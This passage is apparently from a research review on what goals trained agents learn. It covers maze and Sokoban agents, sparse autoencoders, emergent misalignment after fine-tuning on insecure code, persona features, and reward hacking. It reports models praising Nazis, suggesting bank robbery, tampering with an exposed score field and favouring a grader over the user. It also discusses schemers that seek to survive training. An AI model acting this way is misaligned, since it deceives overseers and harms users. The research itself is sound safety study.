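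Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing a single number out of 32,768. When they set one number in a cheese channel to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 cheese channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways.

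They could also influence the agent's pursuit of each target separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference while the agent was choosing its moves. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and both edits worked when applied together. But adding the cheese pattern didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it avoid the corner, so the network doesn't simply have one setting per goal that can be turned up or down.

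The cheese takes up one square and the training region took up 25, so a single network can have targets of different sizes. However, the larger target might be a direction rather than a region, as it may have been in CoinRun. In at least one maze, the agent headed towards the top right but stopped short, and it reached the corner only after the researchers added the corner pattern.

### What decides between competing goals

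If the cheese is nearly always in the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses very little reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. An agent's *regret* is how far its average reward falls below the best possible. If each level gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and going to the corner fails to get the cheese in a fraction α of training levels, a perfect corner-seeker can lose at most 1 in each of those levels, so its regret is at most α. If going to the corner fails in one level in 1,000, its regret is at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score could leave the agent seeking corners.

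Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels that give the agent the highest regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese isn't in its usual place. They proved that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though they sometimes failed. These methods also need the reward to be correct in unusual levels, which is easy to provide for cheese but much harder for a goal such as honesty.

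The amount of training matters too. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it went reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later still, it went straight to the cheese.

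Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory of an idealised learner that balances regret against complexity. In simplified form, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where n is the amount of experience and λ measures the policy's complexity. As an invented example, suppose the corner policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 20, while the cheese policy has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 60. With natural logarithms and n = 1,000, the corner policy scores about 238 and the cheese policy about 434, so the learner favours the corner. With n = 10,000, the scores are about 1,184 and 753, and it favours the cheese. In the real experiment, the estimated complexity rose sharply as the regret fell, as the theory predicts.

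This result counts against the idea that simple goals are small ones. The agent learned a direction first, then a region, and a single square last. The most precise target was the most complex, because the agent had to find out where it was in each new maze.

Experiments with coloured shapes also show that training doesn't consistently favour the smallest cue. An agent could identify an object's colour from one pixel but would need several to identify its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape, 89 per cent of the time. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually influenced agents more than colour. As with image classifiers, which cue has more influence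 seems to depend on the details of the task and the training.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find one object, such as a red cross, or two different objects in successive stages. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including some with new colours and shapes. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

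Goals from the first stage often survived the second, and they affected what the agent learned next. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training raises an object's total value to a fixed level, and the most noticeable features get most of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 10 and shape gets four fifths of every increase. The table shows the values after different kinds of training, starting from zero.

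| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 9.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

In the third row, the black cross starts the second stage with a value of 8 because the agent already values crosses. It needs only 2 more points, and black gets 0.4 of them. The agent ends up valuing red more than black even though its most recent target was black.

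The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it then predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments show how an agent's history shapes its goals, but they don't directly compare small goals with large ones because the objects were all about the same size.

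### Planned routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network called DRC that passes its activity through three layers three times before each move. The network has no built-in model of the game and learned to play from reward alone.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside this network. For each square, they trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but it did far better than a probe that used the same square of the game board. Together, the predictions usually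 formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The network appeared to build several routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The plans that the probes found then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as part of the plan. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts. A similar edit made it push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of about the same size succeeded in 27.8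 per cent of attempts for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing a box.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested harder levels. Its probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster while it circled, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to stall while its plan developed.

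Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan. The network stores planned moves in 59 channels. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Small convolutional kernels extend each route a little at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

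The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network didn't compare rival plans by their value. The later work found that it does compare them in a simple way, but the values it uses don't quite match the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, whereas the strength of a planned route doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes shorter routes because they connect the box to the target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A probe looking for a penalty on long routes could therefore have missed a preference that was obvious from the agent's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly warn that systems pursuing the same goal may use very different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another.

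A plan in Sokoban may cover 50 moves and much of the board just to get one box onto one square. When Bush and colleagues edited the planned route, the agent still took the box to a target.

The goal could be somewhat larger than that. Training gave the agent 1 point for each box on a target and 10 more for completing the level, so it might have learned to value each placed box, the finished puzzle or both. In some levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it placed its first box too early when it didn't have that time. Learning to wait doesn't establish that it values the whole puzzle, because an agent that only wanted as many boxes as possible on targets would also have a reason to wait. A hasty first push can block the other three boxes.

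## Language models: the span of their features and the breadth of what fine-tuning changes

A language model may read a whole book, whereas a Sokoban puzzle fits on one small board. The model's features can cover anything from part of a word to the subject of a long document. Training a finished model further, which researchers call *fine-tuning*, can also change its behaviour more or less broadly. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, they can check how far the change spreads beyond that task.

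### Rewriting activity as a list of features

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Few of them mean anything clear alone, partly because features overlap in superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list as a few active features from a large dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the two steps:

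f = σ(W_enc × a + b_enc)

â = W_dec × f + b_dec

The vector a is the model's activity for one token, and f has one entry for every feature in the dictionary. The function σ usually sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec stores one feature's direction in the model's activity, and the second step adds up the directions of the active features. Researchers train the autoencoder to make â close to a while keeping nearly all entries of f at zero. A common dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, with about 20 active for each token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

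The size of the dictionary affects which features researchers find. In a larger dictionary, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single feature for mathematics, an effect called *feature splitting*. Chanin and colleagues found one dictionary with a feature for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

They also found a less obvious problem, *feature absorption*. Training penalises every active feature, so instead of representing the word "short" with two features, "short" and "starts with S", the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the general feature off. In one dictionary for Gemma, a feature that detected words starting with S fairly well was inactive for "short", and the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter instead. After Chanin and colleagues removed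 that part of its direction, switching the "short" feature off no longer made much difference to whether the model could name the letter.

In a toy dictionary with four features, absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another, and disappeared when all four occurred independently. It also appeared in every dictionary tested for real language models, hundreds in all, and changing the dictionary size or the number of active features didn't eliminate it.

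Both effects concern level of abstraction more than grain. "Algebra" is more specific than "mathematics", but either could describe a whole chapter. "Short" and "starts with S" both apply to a single token. So a large dictionary full of specific features isn't evidence that the model's features are small. A broad feature may also look patchier in the dictionary than it is in the model.

### Features that last

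Grain also depends on whether a method treats tokens separately. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each token's activity on its own, as if neighbouring tokens were unrelated. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption fits language models poorly. In the models studied, the representations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variation in a token's representation.

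Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary dictionaries contain many features such as "the word 'The' at the start of a sentence". To find longer-lasting features, they reserved a fifth of the dictionary and trained those features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens but differ between texts. On exam questions, probes that read the new dictionary's features identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, better than probes that read ordinary dictionaries. The new dictionary's probes identified parts of speech about as well as the others. The new dictionary also reconstructed the model's activity nearly as accurately as ordinary ones.

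Bhalla and colleagues then varied the method on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The table shows how each variation changed the probes' scores.

| Change to the method | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a random recent token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve half the dictionary instead of a fifth | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
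| Match neighbours without contrasting different texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The language model was the same in every row, so a finding that a model's features are mostly about single tokens may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature lasts. Every feature has a state h, which the autoencoder updates at each token:

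new h = λ × old h + (1 − λ) × current activation

A feature with a λ of 0.5 loses half of its state after one token. With a λ of 0.99, this takes about 69 tokens, and at the upper limit of 0.999 it takes about 693. Training raises a feature's λ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct the model's later activity.

Most features were short-lived, but a few lasted much longer. The short-lived ones often responded to letters, parts of words or nouns. The long-lived ones were more often active at punctuation and conjunctions, and together they tracked the text's subject. In a text spliced together from several exam subjects, a probe using the longest-lasting features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe using features that the researchers had chosen with the subject labels. But the two groups of features that Bhalla and colleagues had set up in advance did not clearly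 differ in how long their features lasted.

Some of this persistence comes from the autoencoder, which has its own memory. But Luo and colleagues also found persistence with ordinary autoencoders. After a feature became active, the model's activity stayed aligned with that feature's direction for longer in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences.

Some evidence also suggests that behaviour depends on long-lasting features. Luo and colleagues had Gemma read records of another AI agent's work and judge whether a web page or email had contained a hidden malicious instruction. Pushing Gemma's activity along the directions of long-lasting features changed its verdict more consistently than using ordinary features, even hundreds of tokens after the instruction. Bhalla and colleagues found that strengthening their longer-lasting features changed what a model wrote about, while strengthening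 ordinary ones often made it repeat a word.

Language models have features of many lengths, as Lang would expect, though most found so far are short. But length in a text, like width in a picture, is a poor guide to size in the world. A feature that stays active throughout an article on enzymes spans thousands of tokens but concerns something a few nanometres across, while the single word "war" can refer to an event that covers a continent.

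### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, though the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

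To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and for how coherent it was. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on values and at least 50 on coherence, so that gibberish didn't count. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

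Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly didn't either when the user's request explained that the code was for a computer security class. The insecure code was nearly identical with and without that explanation, so the difference seems to lie in what the answer implies about its author. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but that may not be true of someone who supplies it to a teacher.

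In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad answer. They wrote correct and incorrect datasets on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on any of the incorrect datasets, but not on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in models trained by reinforcement learning.

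### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while the model read pretraining text, the huge and mostly human-written collection from which a language model first learns. They then tested the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. For each one, they added its direction to the original model's activity to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activity to see whether this reduced misalignment.

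The ten features with the strongest effects included several for sarcasm, one for scathing reviews and one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

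Many of the ten features describe a long stretch of a document, and the exact words that activate them have no obvious connection to what they represent. They are therefore among the larger features in a language model, measured by how much text they describe. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened the ones that would give such bad answers. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

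Later work supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

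*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since only the prompt differed, any difference in the model's activity on the response had to come from what the prompt implied about the speaker. These differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated topics.

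Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. So the directions existed before fine-tuning, and the broad change depended on them. But Nadaf studied only one model, with 14 billion weights. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions before he studied it, so he couldn't tell whether the directions came from pretraining.

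### A general and a narrow solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice or to give harmful answers in general, since both rules fit the data. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), which provides the most direct evidence so far that training can favour a broad disposition over a narrow one.

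They first needed a model that had learned only the narrow rule, which ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce. They got one by penalising changes to the model's behaviour outside the subject of the bad advice:

training loss = error on the bad advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

KL divergence here measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad advice on one subject while answering other questions normally, so a network can represent the narrow solution.

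Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions, mainly on efficiency and stability. They measured efficiency by how large a change to the model each solution needed to fit the bad advice, and the general solution fitted it better with a smaller change. They tested stability by disturbing the solutions, and the general one held up better. The narrow solution also needed the penalty to keep it in place. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread to other subjects.

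An invented example shows how a smaller change can be the broader one. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, both starting at zero. Raising g makes all its answers more harmful, and raising n affects only its medical answers:

harm in medical answers = 3g + n

harm in other answers = 3g

The training data contain only medical answers, with a harm of 10. Each unit of g has three times the effect of a unit of n, so gradient descent raises g three times as fast. It stops at g = 3 and n = 1, where medical answers have a harm of 10 and other answers have a harm of 9. The total change is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. If a penalty holds g at zero, n must rise to 10, a change about three times as large. Both solutions fit the data perfectly. If developers then removed the penalty and kept even a slight pressure towards small weights, training would drift back towards the general solution.

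The result depends on g having more effect per unit than n. The medical data doesn't create this difference, so it must come from what the model learned earlier. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence of this, because the general solution's direction affected the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow solution's direction did.

Other attempts to reach a narrow solution have had mixed results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that was clearly better behaved and fitted the advice equally well. When Nadaf blocked the persona directions, the model failed to learn the bad behaviour at all, instead of falling back on the narrow rule.

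Kaczér and colleagues had a similar failure when they applied a KL penalty to the bad data instead of to data on other subjects. They had more success when they mixed in ordinary questions with good answers, chosen because misaligned models assigned those answers much lower probability than an aligned model did. This largely prevented broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow bad behaviour. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels had a comparable effect. In both cases, the broad or mistaken rule was easier to learn until the training data included examples that counted against it.

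### Broad behaviour in narrow circumstances

A disposition can be broad because it leads to many kinds of bad behaviour or because it operates in many circumstances. Dubiński and colleagues showed that it can be broad in the first way without being broad in the second. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they asked for the answers in a template resembling the coding tasks, the rate was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code.

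In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Those answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the range of bad behaviour was still wide, although narrow circumstances triggered it. A newer model trained on the control data involving a computer security class showed a similar gap, behaving badly when questions hinted at an educational purpose.

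Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that ordinary generalisation from similar examples explains much of the effect. They measured the distance between the original model's representation of each test question and its average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated the correlations from averages over small groups of questions, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

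The form of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also questioned an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different bad data develop nearly the same direction for misalignment. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 4 to 15 per cent.

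Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. They tested this by telling ordinary models to act evil. On average, distance from the training data didn't predict how harmful the answers were, but the models differed widely. In one of the four, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.66 after the instruction to be evil and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test couldn't distinguish the two in that model. A more cautious conclusion is that several overlapping characters or habits are involved, and that fine-tuning strengthens different ones depending on the data. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to write about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful suggestions.

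### Failed replications

The effect is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues had earlier produced misalignment rates of 40 per cent in a model with 14 billion weights by fine-tuning it on bad advice instead of code.

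Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models had usually learned most of the coding task before they showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

This fits poorly with the claim that the general solution is easier, since one might expect a model to find an easier solution first. But the two findings could both be right, because Soligo and colleagues compared finished solutions and didn't claim that a model reaches the general one sooner. A small but broad change might also begin early and go unnoticed, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe until the difference became statistically significant. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code already pushed his model towards misaligned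 answers, but a step on ordinary chat pushed it further in the same direction, so this is weak evidence of an early start.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of one of the original controls. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version, which should have been safer.

Quick repairs may also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that 35 short training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and that the same amount of correct health advice worked almost as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), an equally rapid recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate can fail to distinguish a loss of ability from a change of behaviour. Two models with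 the same rate may also behave badly in different ways. Training on narrow data sometimes produces a broad change, but how often depends on the model, the data, the length of training and the questions asked.

### An abstract trait and a large goal

If fine-tuning does strengthen something like a villainous character, that trait is highly abstract, because insulting a user, recommending fraud and hiding a flaw in a program all express it. Its grain may still be small, since an insult can take only one sentence. Its scope may be small too, because a model that only makes its current answer sound villainous has nothing left to pursue once the answer ends. The comparison between the general and narrow solutions therefore shows a pull towards abstraction, which is different from a pull towards goals about large parts of the world.

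Some of the misaligned answers describe large ambitions, such as ruling the world. They show that the model can represent such a goal, and the experiments with persona features show that its answers depend on features for bad characters. But villains in fiction often talk about ruling the world, so a model that imitates them would write such things whether or not it would act on them. Answers to short questions can't settle whether it would. A better test would give the model a long task in which it could quietly gain influence, with no cue to talk like a villain, and check whether its actions over many steps served that end.

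The results are more informative about what makes a disposition simple. Ngo argued in 2024 that simplicity leads towards molecular squiggles, but in these experiments the disposition that needed the smaller change was a broad human character trait. This fits his earlier suggestion that a goal is simple for an agent if the agent can state it in concepts it already uses. The trait that changes can be surprising. Li and colleagues describe a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, that also caused misalignment even though it contained nothing harmful.

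Pretraining on human text probably supplied the broad concept. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues more generally that such training gives AI systems representations that are human-like in many ways. People write far more about untrustworthy characters than about people who are trustworthy on every subject except medicine. A network trained only on chemical structures might easily learn quite different dispositions. If the dishwashing robot had learned only from kitchen footage, it would have no concept of a dishonest worker. If its developers had instead built it on a language model and trained it to hide dirty plates at the back of the rack, it might start to cut corners on other jobs too.

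## Models trained by reward: the grader's cues or the wider outcome

Fine-tuning on written examples trains a language model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings. The score itself then becomes another possible goal for the model.

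Suppose reinforcement learning has produced a coding assistant whose programs nearly always score well. At least four kinds of goal would explain its behaviour:

| Possible goal | Grain | Scope | Level of abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing line that says the code works | one sentence | the current answer | low |
| A high score from whatever grades the work | one verdict | the current task | high |
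| A program that does what the user needs | a whole program in use | as long as the user needs it | high |
| As much influence as possible over the future | institutions, over years | decades or longer, anywhere | high |

How fine-grained the second goal is depends on what the model takes a score to be. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post with a mathematical model of reinforcement learning, mentions three possibilities: what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights, and the number stored at a particular memory location. A stored number is a tiny physical pattern, so a goal about it would be nearly as fine-grained as a squiggle. But an agent that wants one high number for its current task has no reason to fill the universe with copies of that number.

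### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in a successful attempt, including parts that had nothing to do with the success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it is

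change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and score ÷ average score

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are long. Long answers score 0.7 on average and short ones 0.5, so the average is 0.54. If each round of training changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its score, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.032. Dividing by 0.54 gives about 0.06, so the share of long answers rises from 20 to 26 per cent. If the gap in scores lasted for ten rounds, the share would reach 88 per cent.

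The grader in this example may not reward length directly. Long answers may score better only because more of them include a worked solution, so training could increase length as a side effect of rewarding worked solutions. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt, their estimates closely tracked how the traits actually changed.

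Models can also exploit flaws in the grader, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained on human feedback often write text that a reward model scores very highly but people rate badly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found several such shortcuts in four controlled environments. Some models responded to a surface cue, copying text to do better on automatic measures, and some changed the score itself by altering a field that the environment had left exposed. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as a shortcut spread, so developers who checked only performance would have missed the shortcut.

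### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioral selection model* to predict which motivations training will produce. They consider *cognitive patterns*, meaning any parts of a model's processing that influence its actions, such as habits or goals. A pattern spreads to the extent that the actions it leads to cause training, and later the developers, to keep it. For the coding assistant, the causes might run in this order:

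code passes the tests → high score → training strengthens the pattern → developers release the model → long-term influence

A pattern could aim at any step in this chain and produce the same behaviour in training. A *schemer* wants something at the far end, such as power decades from now, and tries to get through training to get it. A *fitness-seeker* wants selection for its own sake, or wants something just before selection, such as a high score. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower drives that together score well, such as drives to flatter users and to write the expected test answers into the code.

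Schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges can be equally good at getting selected, so selection alone doesn't determine which one training produces. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the outcome depends on "implicit priors", including any tendency of training to favour simpler patterns. Schemers and fitness-seekers each have a single goal that applies in every situation, so training may strengthen that goal more often than it strengthens any one part of a kludge. But a schemer also needs to reason that being selected will help it later, and to check whether this is still true. If that reasoning never changes what it does in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

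This kind of simplicity has little to do with a goal's scale. A schemer's final goal could be almost anything, including molecular squiggles, and nothing in the model suggests it would be small-scale. Redwood Research's argument about extra reasoning counts equally against schemers with large-scale goals and squiggle maximizers. The argument is also fairly weak, since nobody has measured how quickly unused reasoning of this kind disappears.

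### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

*Reward-seeking* means choosing actions because they are expected to score well with whatever grades the system. *Physics of RL* compares it with local skills, which work in one training environment and involve no reasoning about the grader. Each approach has a starting level of success, a rate of improvement, and a degree to which practice in one environment helps in others.

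The variety of training environments could matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that within a single environment, a local trick gains strength five times as fast as reasoning about the grader. Suppose also that practice at the local trick helps nowhere else, while practice at reasoning about the grader carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength. With N environments, reasoning about the grader gains 1 + 0.1 × (N − 1) units in each one for every 5 that the local trick gains. The two grow equally fast at 41 environments, and beyond that reasoning about the grader grows faster.

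In the post's simulations, more varied training could offset rarer reward-seeking at the start. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The post calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as that learning a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general theory, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups. They hope such measurements will let researchers test rival arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

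There is some evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens general rules as a unit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* studied a model that had to learn when to switch from a tool that usually works to another, such as from a key to a hammer when opening a chest. Out of 210 training runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some. If training had strengthened each rule separately, we would expect many more runs to have learned only some. The runs seem to have learned, or failed to learn, a single skill of switching tools when the usual one fails.

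That skill also had to occur often enough for training to reward it. When the model seldom tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key, and the hammer's small initial probability fell by between a quarter and a half. A tendency to think about graders might likewise disappear if it is rare at first and simpler habits already score well.

A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of trying to do what the user wants. So varied training may favour abstract strategies over narrow ones without favouring reward-seeking in particular. To tell a model that serves users from one that seeks reward, researchers need cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

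### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious test is to tell a model that its grader and its user disagree. In one handpicked example, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked to give a random odd number, but a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the testers hope to see.

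*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if some claim about graders were true. These documents described what graders reward but not how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy a response from them.

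They first used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. It wasn't enough to teach a model that the grader likes double quotation marks, because the model might infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the fraction of programs with double quotation marks, their measure is

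gap = logit(R in the first copy) − logit(R in the second copy)

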